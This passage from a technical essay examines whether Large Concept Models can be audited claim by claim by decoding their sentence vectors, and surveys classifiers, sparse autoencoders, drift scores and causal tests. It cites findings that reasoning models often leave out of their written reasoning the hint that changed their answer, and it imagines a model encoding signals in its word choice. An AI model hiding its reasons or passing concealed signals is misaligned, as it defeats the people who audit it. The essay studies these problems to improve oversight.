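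Another of Meta's experiments shows that better vectors don't guarantee better text. The team gave fragile sentences less weight in training, using a small network to estimate fragility. In the Wikipedia test, the real next sentence was then closer to the prediction than 80.7% of the comparison sentences were, up from 78.8%. But the decoded sentences fitted the preceding text less well, scoring 1.193 instead of 1.307 on a measure based on GPT-2's word probabilities. Meta kept the unweighted loss.

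Musacchio and colleagues take Mimir's lower round-trip distances as a sign that the decoder can turn its predictions into coherent sentences. The distances don't measure coherence, so they can't establish this, although the team also checked outputs by hand. They also don't show that the sentences express what the predicted vectors contained. Part of the difference in distance could come from language. If the team decoded each prediction into its document's language, re-encoding the text would restore that language's full offset, even if the predictor had got the offset slightly wrong. This would bring the round-trip vector closer to the real sentence for a reason unrelated to the proposition.

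All these figures also come from single predictions made with real sentences as context. When an LCM writes a long text, its context fills up with its own predictions, so errors may accumulate.

A more direct test would measure the distance from x̂ to r and compare it with the same distance for real sentences, which is zero whenever the decoder returns the exact wording. Neither group reports this test. Even a small distance would need checking for a change in meaning, because adding "not" to a sentence might shift its vector very little.

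### What the next prediction receives

Meta's LCM continues from its raw predictions, so anything in a predicted vector that the decoded text leaves out can influence later sentences. Musacchio and colleagues state that Mimir likewise adds each denoised vector to its inputs before predicting the next one.

Other systems, including SONAR-LLM, decode the predicted vector and encode the text again before continuing. Dragunov and colleagues describe only SONAR-LLM's training, in which the next input is the vector of the real sentence. When the released model generates text, it decodes several candidate predictions, encodes each sentence and continues from the new vectors, keeping the candidates with the most probable text. This suits its training, which rewards a predicted vector for making the decoder write the right sentence, regardless of where the vector lies.

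*SentenceVAE* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2024) probably also decodes each predicted vector into text and re-encodes it. The paper says that its language model receives vectors "encoded by the sentence encoder", but it doesn't explain how a newly generated sentence is fed back into the model, and it uses the same symbol for encoded and predicted vectors. *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) names SentenceVAE as the inspiration for its own decode-and-re-encode procedure.

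Decoded text affects later predictions only if it is re-encoded. Suppose two predicted vectors, x̂ and x̂ + δ, decode to the same sentence, "Repairs will take six weeks." If the model re-encodes the text, both lead to the same next input, so δ can have no effect on anything that follows. If the model passes on the raw vector, δ remains in the context and may change every later sentence. The text is then a side output, so replacing the decoder or correcting a decoded sentence would not change later predictions unless someone also encoded the correction and substituted its vector.

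If the model re-encodes each decoded sentence before predicting the next, the text is the complete record of what it passes from one new sentence to the next. This matters to anyone checking the model by reading its output. Readers still can't see the computation within each step, and they could miss information carried by the choice of words. Decoding errors also become part of the context. In an example from An and colleagues, the largest version of their encoder and decoder reproduced a count from one to ten with "seven" and "eight" swapped. A model that re-encoded this output would continue from the wrong order.

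Hwang and colleagues compared the two arrangements. They used GPT-2 with its own sentence vectors, so they didn't test SONAR or an LCM. They trained an encoder and decoder to reconstruct each reasoning step for one kind of vector, and to predict the next step for the other. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Task | Reconstruction vectors, re-encoded | Reconstruction vectors, raw | Prediction vectors, re-encoded | Prediction vectors, raw |
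|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 83.6 | 86.0 | 91.4 | 92.6 |
| Common sense | 28.5 | 27.5 | 35.2 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics | 38.9 | 29.6 | 39.0 | 37.4 |
| Planning | 32.9 | 30.8 | 70.0 | 70.5 |

Reconstruction vectors are more like SONAR's than prediction vectors are. With reconstruction vectors, passing on the raw vector instead of re-encoding the decoded text lowered the mathematics score by 9.3 points, probably because small errors in numbers built up from step to step. Re-encoding removes errors too small to change the text. With prediction vectors, the raw and re-encoded scores differed by less than 2 points on every task. A third kind, trained partly to resemble the reconstruction vectors, scored higher on planning when passed on raw (80.8%) than when re-encoded (76.3%). The raw vectors may have contained something useful that the text omitted, but a difference of this size in a single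 comparison could also be due to chance.

The team then added random noise to the vectors during reasoning. Accuracy fell faster with raw vectors than with re-encoding, and faster in mathematics than in common-sense questions. They attribute re-encoding's advantage to the decoding step, which forces each vector back to a definite sentence. Re-encoding also takes more computation than using raw vectors. On the planning task, it needed about 52 billion operations per problem, compared with about 29 billion for raw vectors and 59 billion for ordinary word-by-word reasoning.

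When a model reasons in raw vectors, the decoded text can point to a different answer from the one the model gives. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, the question asked why a hungry person would go fishing, and the options included "have fun" and "catching fish". The last two sentences decoded before the answer called fishing a recreational activity, and one of them said that people do it for fun. The model answered "catching fish". Hwang and colleagues also decoded the predictor's internal state between those two sentences and got a statement that catching fish provides food, which supports the answer much better. But the model also receives the question as input at every step, so the answer may not have depended on any of these sentences.

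Mimir's public weights would allow a similar comparison in SONAR's space. With the same context and the same initial diffusion noise, one could continue the text once from the predicted vector and once from the vector obtained by re-encoding its decoded text. If the two continuations regularly differed in content, the decoded text would be missing some of what shaped the next sentence. The test would need a control that moves the predicted vector the same distance in a random direction, because diffusion might turn any small change into a different sentence.

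## Whether concept vectors allow a model to be audited proposition by proposition

Auditing a model proposition by proposition means reading, one claim at a time, what it passes from step to step. For an LCM, the idea depends on four premises:

1. Information passes between steps only through concept vectors.
2. Each concept vector stands for one proposition.
3. The decoder states that proposition faithfully.
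4. The sequence of propositions shows why the model produced the next one.

If all four are true, the decoded sentences completely record what the model worked with and explain what it wrote next. Otherwise, a careful reader could still miss something that shaped the output.

### Who has claimed that concept-level models are easier to interpret

Barrault and colleagues at Meta list better readability and "local interactive edits by a user" as benefits of an explicit hierarchy, but neither amounts to an audit. A user would presumably make such edits by changing one sentence's vector and leaving the others alone.

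In *The Future of AI Exploring the Potential of Large Concept Models*, Ahmad and Goel (2025) call LCMs "ideal for interactive AI systems that require high interpretability". They reason that an LCM explicitly models how whole ideas relate, while a token model's reasoning is implicit in patterns of tokens. They reviewed technical reports, blog posts, YouTube videos and social media, and didn't test a model.

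*Large Concept Models: a Paradigm Shift in AI Reasoning*, an article on the software site InfoQ, says LCMs offer "clear reasoning trails", but also that they are harder to audit because their internal pathways are difficult to understand. Some of its favorable claims apply to a different kind of system. The article describes LCMs as using knowledge graphs with explicit links, such as one from drought to crop yield, but Meta's predictor is a transformer that receives only sentence vectors.

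There is still a reasonable case for auditing at the concept level. People already check arguments sentence by sentence, and an LCM has about one position for every 19 tokens, so it has far fewer positions to inspect than a token-level model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses sentences as its unit of explanation, on the grounds that a sentence can be a complete thought, and cites LCMs as a parallel. But it analyzes text from ordinary language models, which suggests that sentence-level auditing doesn't require an LCM.

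### What happens between two vectors

The predictor computes a hidden state (an internal vector) for every position at every layer. In the simplest LCM, the state for sentence n at layer ℓ depends on the states of all sentences up to n at the layer below:

$$h_n^{(\ell)}=F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_n^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Only the lowest states, h⁽⁰⁾, come directly from the concept vectors. In the two-tower models, the denoising network takes the context network's hidden states as input, so it doesn't receive the earlier concept vectors directly.

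An audit of the concept vectors could miss a conclusion that the model draws without writing it down. Suppose the context says "Crews can only repair the crack in dry weather" and then "The rainy season lasts until April." The hidden state at the second sentence might represent that repairs must wait until April. The model could next write a sentence about traffic, and then use the conclusion about repairs to write "The bridge will reopen in May." An auditor would find the sentences about dry weather and the rainy season in the concept vectors, but perhaps not the conclusion that repairs must wait.

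The hidden states contain no information independent of the concept vectors, the model's parameters and the random noise used in diffusion, so an auditor with all three can replay a run. But reproducing a computation doesn't necessarily explain it. For example, someone can reconstruct a chess position from the list of moves without knowing why a program chose its next move. In Meta's smaller two-tower model, the 13-layer network runs 40 times for each sentence, which makes 520 layer computations between one concept vector and the next.

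*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) presents Thought Gestalt, a model in which sentence vectors are a stricter bottleneck than in an LCM. It writes each sentence token by token and has access to earlier sentences only through a memory of up to 40 vectors, one per sentence. Every layer that reads the memory gets the same finished vectors. But each vector can also draw on the sentences before it, so it may hold much more than its own sentence's proposition. The model also has no decoder that turns a stored vector back into text. It therefore satisfies the first premise better than an LCM does, but makes the next two harder to satisfy.

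### One proposition, faithfully decoded

SONAR only partly passes the three tests for a vector that represents a proposition. Paraphrases lie close together, and swapping roles usually changes the vector. But no published test seems to show that one claim in a compound sentence can be read separately from the others. The sentence splitter also puts some compound sentences into a single vector and cuts others in half.

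An auditor could try to solve this after decoding by using a segmentation program to split each compound sentence into its separate claims. That would help a reader check facts, but it wouldn't show whether the predictor handles the claims separately, because the program operates on the text and would work just as well on a token model's output.

The decoder creates another gap because it can ignore differences in the vector, such as the offset between English and Spanish, that the predictor may still use. Re-encoding each decoded sentence would close this gap, but it would require extra computation and introduce some decoding errors. It may also help an LCM, because the predictor's context in training consists of vectors of real sentences, and the vector of a re-encoded sentence is closer to those than a raw prediction is.

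Even then, a sentence's wording could carry information that a reader would overlook. For example, a model might write "shut" when it is going to recommend repairs and "closed" otherwise. Paraphrasing each sentence before re-encoding it would disrupt such a signal, but could change the meaning. With both safeguards, only ordinary text passes from one new sentence to the next, so the auditor has about the same material as someone reading a token model's written reasoning.

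### Whether the sequence explains the next sentence

Suppose a model writes "Inspectors found a crack. The mayor faces an election in May. The bridge will stay closed until June." A reader will probably take the crack as the reason for the closure, but even perfect decoding of the vectors wouldn't show whether the model relied on the crack, the election, both, or a common pattern in news stories about bridges.

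Token models have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning was readable but left out the hint that had changed the answer.

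A token model is easier to audit than Meta's LCM in one respect, because the tokens it writes are exactly what it receives at the next step. The LCM receives a raw vector, which the decoded sentence may describe incompletely. Both models do much computation that never appears as text. The LCM has the advantage of fewer positions to examine, though a researcher can also group a token model's output into sentences.

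Researchers can test whether readable text affects an answer by replacing the text and checking whether the answer changes. *Listen-to-Reason* (2026) applies this test to a system that answers questions about audio clips. The system produces short text descriptions of a clip, and the language model Qwen2.5-7B answers using only those descriptions and a transcript.

| What Qwen2.5-7B received | Score on MMAU | Score on MMAR |
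|---|---|---|
| Transcript and the clip's own descriptions | 68.3 | 51.6 |
| Transcript only | 60.1 | 47.8 |
| Transcript and another clip's descriptions | 55.0 | 46.4 |

The wrong descriptions did more harm than having none, which is good evidence that the model used the text and that the descriptions matter as a group. This result doesn't show which description led to a particular answer, or whether the model used that description for the reason a reader would expect.

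A similar test on an LCM could be more precise. A researcher would replace one context vector, x_j, with the vector of a sentence that reverses the claim ("Inspectors found no crack"), and rerun the predictor with the same diffusion noise. As a control, they would also replace x_j with the vector of a paraphrase. If only the reversal changes the claim in the next sentence, the proposition caused the change. If the paraphrase changes it as much, the model is responding to wording or is sensitive to any disturbance. The researcher should compare the meanings of the decoded sentences, not their vectors, because a claim and its reversal can have very similar vectors in SONAR's space.

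This test can miss a cause when there are several. If the context mentions both a crack and a snapped cable, the model might still predict the closure when either one is removed, even though it used both. Removing every pair of sentences in turn would help, but a context of 20 sentences has 190 pairs.

### Classifiers on SONAR vectors

A classifier is the easiest way to check a vector for something that the decoded text may leave out. Meta's MuTox, for example, detects toxic language from the SONAR vectors of speech or text. Researchers have also trained classifiers on SONAR vectors to identify topics and to distinguish normal from jumbled word order. These classifiers were trained on vectors of real sentences or recordings, but the vectors an LCM predicts may lie elsewhere in the space.

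An auditor might learn most by running the classifier twice, once on the predicted vector and once on the vector produced by re-encoding its decoded text. A prediction that has a high toxicity score before decoding but looks harmless afterward would deserve attention. The two scores should sometimes disagree because the vectors differ anyway, so the auditor would first have to measure how often this happens with harmless predictions.

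A classifier can detect only the properties someone trained it to detect, such as whether a sentence is about bridges or contains a threat. It wouldn't list the sentence's claims.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

Sparse autoencoders try to find properties without anyone choosing them in advance. The method starts from the idea that a vector of 1,024 numbers mixes together a few properties out of many thousands that it could represent. It works as follows:

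1. The autoencoder multiplies the vector x by a large matrix and adds a constant, which gives one score for each of m possible features.
2. It keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. Each feature has its own direction dᵢ in the original space. The autoencoder multiplies these directions by the remaining scores zᵢ and adds them up to approximate x.
4. Training adjusts the matrices and directions to make the approximation closer.

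$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i z_i d_i+b_{\text{dec}}$$

For "The bridge closed on Monday", the remaining features might correspond to bridges, closures, weekdays and the past tense. The autoencoder provides only their directions and scores, so someone has to work out what each feature means from the sentences that activate it most strongly.

Pochinkov and Darmawan first compared four versions of this method, each with 16,384 features, on about 10 million SONAR vectors. They then trained the larger version, with 131,072 features, in around 32 hours on a single A100 GPU, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

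To label a feature, Pochinkov and Darmawan gave the language model GPT-OSS-120B the ten sentences that activated it most. The model wrote a description, then used it to sort 12 sentences, four that strongly activated the feature and eight random ones. In their example, the description was "sentences that include a lexical item referring to a cat", and the model sorted all 12 correctly. They caution that high scores show self-consistency, because the same model wrote and tested the descriptions. The test is also easy. Few random sentences mention animals, so a broader description such as "mentions an animal" might have scored just as well. Even an accurate description of this feature would not show an auditor what a sentence claims about the cat.

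Results for other encoders are more detailed. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already applied the method to text embeddings and used the features to alter search results. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained autoencoders on vectors from SimLM, an encoder for searching text passages. They varied the number of active features and measured what the approximation lost. They also gave a language model nine passages that activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out.

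| Active features | Variation lost | Search score (originally 0.411) | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 16.4% | 0.338 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 76.4% |

With more active features, the approximation keeps more of the vector, but each feature becomes harder to interpret. An auditor wants both a close approximation and interpretable features, and these results suggest that improving one worsens the other.

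Given the labeled features of one passage, human annotators picked it out from among nine random passages 94.3% of the time. Random passages usually differ in topic, however, so a harder test for an auditor would be to distinguish a passage from a copy that reverses its main claim.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, used 32 active features to capture 92.6% of the variation in vectors from E5, another encoder. Many of the features are quite specific, such as one for references to the number 21. Another responds to the football club Ajax, a ship called Ajax and the mythological hero, which share little except a name. A feature labelled as the critical reception of music responds both to songs with favourable reviews and to songs with mixed ones, so a reader can tell from it that a sentence is about reviews, but not what the reviews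 said.

### Why a list of features is not a proposition

The deeper difficulty is that propositions have structure. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, there are about 100 million propositions of the form "Ana warned Ben", so an autoencoder with 131,072 features can't give each one its own feature. It could represent them all by combining 2,100 features, one for each name as subject, one for each name as object and one for each verb.

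Features that each mark a subject, object or verb would be enough for a single clause, but not for two. "Ana warned Ben and Carl thanked Dora" has the same subjects, objects and verbs as "Carl warned Ben and Ana thanked Dora", so both sentences would have the same list of active features. Features such as "Ana as the one who warns" would separate them, but the same small vocabulary would then need 200,000 features. The autoencoder might instead encode the pairing in how strongly each feature is active, in which case the auditor would need another method to read it.

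The approximation may also lose differences in meaning that change the vector only slightly. In the earlier invented example, "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" have vectors of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the squared distance between them is 0.02. If the autoencoder represented both by their midpoint, the squared error for each would be 0.02/4 = 0.005. The total variance of SONAR vectors is about 0.70 times their squared average length, so this error is about 0.7% of the variance. An autoencoder could therefore capture 99% of the variance and still make the two sentences indistinguishable.

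Finding interpretable features in a network also doesn't show that the network learned to use them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders produced similarly interpretable features from trained transformers and from transformers with random parameters. Some of the structure must therefore come from the text itself. *SAEBench* evaluated more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures and found that better scores on the usual training metrics don't reliably lead to better practical performance.

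To test whether an LCM uses a feature, a researcher could subtract its contribution from a context vector and rerun the predictor:

$$x'=x-z_i d_i$$

This leaves the rest of the vector intact, including the part the autoencoder failed to capture. In a similar experiment with search, Shin and Kim switched off a feature for industrial safety in a query about safety guidelines, and the top result dropped to ninth place. For an LCM, the researcher would also have to remove random features of similar strength for comparison. Even that control needs care. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) tests concept layers in an emotion classifier and reports that removing the most important dimensions changed the output far more than removing random ones. But the largest gap came from a model whose single narrow layer made any targeted removal disruptive. The gap measures how much the model depends on those dimensions,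 and doesn't show that their labels are right.

Another option is to build readable concepts into the model from the start. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes language models with a concept module, which the company says can explain any generated token in terms of concepts people can understand. An LCM has no comparable module. Each of its concept vectors corresponds to a sentence, but the vector's contents still need interpreting.

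### Decoding the states inside a model

Decoding intermediate states as sentences could show some of the computation between concept vectors. Hwang and colleagues built a tool called SentenceLens to do this. In their fishing example, it revealed the unwritten statement about food.

*ParaScopes* (2025) used SONAR to examine the internal states of an ordinary token model. It trained a map from those states to the SONAR vector of the paragraph the model was about to write, then used SONAR's decoder to turn the predicted vector into text. A second method, which needed no training, copied the internal state at a paragraph break into a fresh run of the same model with an almost blank prompt and let the model continue. If the continuation resembles the original next paragraph, the copied state must have held information about that paragraph.

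Like any decoder, both methods can produce a fluent paragraph from vague input. The trained map may learn what usually follows a topic and then supply details that the model had not represented. Many paragraphs are also too long for SONAR to handle well.

LCMs seem well suited to this kind of decoding because their output is already in SONAR's space. The simplest version ends with a linear map from the predictor's final hidden state to a SONAR vector. A researcher could apply the same map to an earlier layer and decode the result, although earlier layers may arrange information differently. In a diffusion LCM, a researcher could decode the predictor's estimate of the clean vector after each of the 40 steps. That might show an early choice between a sentence about repairs and one about traffic, even when the final text mentions only repairs.

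The tools differ a good deal in where researchers have tested them:

| Tool | Where researchers have tried it | Main obstacle to a full audit |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | SONAR vectors of real text and speech | Checks only properties chosen in advance |
| Sparse autoencoder | SONAR, SimLM and E5 vectors | Lists features without saying how they combine |
| SentenceLens | A sentence-level model based on GPT-2 | The decoder may add content |
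| Map to SONAR, then decode | A token model's internal states | The map and the decoder may both add content |

No published test seems to have used any of them to audit the vectors that an LCM predicts.

### Audits that ask for less

Some useful checks don't need a complete list of propositions. Topic screening, for example, only has to select sentences for a person to read. Suppose 100 sentences in a million contain dangerous instructions, and a classifier flags 95% of them and 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,100 sentences, of which only 95 are dangerous. A flag is therefore very poor evidence that a particular sentence is dangerous, but the screening reduces the number of sentences a person has to read by 99%.

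Sparse features can also help compare large collections of text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used features from the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 others, and their method recovered the combinations. A language model given the same texts found the combinations inconsistently. An auditor could use this method to compare the outputs of two LCMs without access to either model's vectors. It would reveal a new habit or bias, but it wouldn't explain an individual sentence.

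Drift detection looks for a text that is leaving its source material. Kersting and colleagues do this with SONAR vectors, using a reference corpus such as the US Code of Federal Regulations. They take the change D from one sentence's vector to the next and compare it with the changes that follow similar sentences in the corpus. If those have a weighted mean μ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the score is

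$$\zeta=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\frac{D_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right|,$$

where the sum covers the k coordinates in which D differs most from μ. They used the ten nearest corpus sentences and set k to 50. A low score means that the step is typical of the corpus, and a high score means that it is unusual. They label scores in between "unsure", which is sensible when a person can check the doubtful cases.

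In one test, a language model answered questions about the 2016 regulations without access to the text, and a stronger model judged whether the regulations supported each answer. The average score was 1.23 for supported answers and 1.58 for contradicted ones, with intermediate groups falling between them. On average, the score rose as support weakened, but a difference of this size leaves room for many errors on individual answers.

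Wording also affects the score. In one of their examples, a pair of sentences taken directly from the regulations scored almost zero, while a faithful rewrite scored 1.04. The method also can't distinguish a false statement from a new one, and Kersting and colleagues use the same score to detect novelty in literature. Its best feature for an auditor is that it retrieves the corpus passages behind each score, so a person can read them and decide. The formula could be applied to an LCM's predicted vectors without decoding them, but the published tests used text.

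It should also be possible to find the sentence where a text went wrong. Suppose an LCM ends a report by saying that the bridge is safe, although the opening sentences say that it is cracked. A researcher could restart the model many times from the first k vectors and record the share of runs, p_k, that reach the false conclusion. Sentence k is suspect if

$$p_k-p_{k-1}$$

is large. If p₃ is 8% and p₄ is 71%, for example, sentence 4 is the place to look.

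With an LCM, the researcher can also replace the fourth vector with the encoding of its own decoded text. If the error rate stays near 71%, the text alone is enough to cause the errors. If it falls back towards 8%, the errors came from something in the original vector that the text didn't contain. This wouldn't fully explain the model's reasoning, but an engineer would know whether to examine the text or what else the vector encodes. The restarts also work on token models, but those models have no gap between vector and text for the replacement to test, because their written tokens pass unchanged to the next step.

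### Which models outsiders can test

Most of these experiments require a trained predictor, and Musacchio and colleagues report that Meta never publicly released the trained parameters of its LCM. Outsiders therefore can't repeat Meta's tests on the 7B model or examine its hidden states, and a replacement trained with Meta's public code might behave differently.

Mimir is the closest available substitute. Musacchio and colleagues pretrained it in about a month on 16 GPUs, which suggests that a university group could train variants for controlled comparisons. Dragunov and colleagues have also released SONAR-LLM checkpoints, but that model re-encodes its sentences during generation, so it can't be used to test what information raw vectors carry forward.

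Pochinkov and Darmawan have published their trained autoencoder, so researchers could apply it to Mimir's predictions before and after re-encoding and see which features disappear. They would first have to check that the autoencoder works on predicted vectors, because it was trained on vectors of real sentences.
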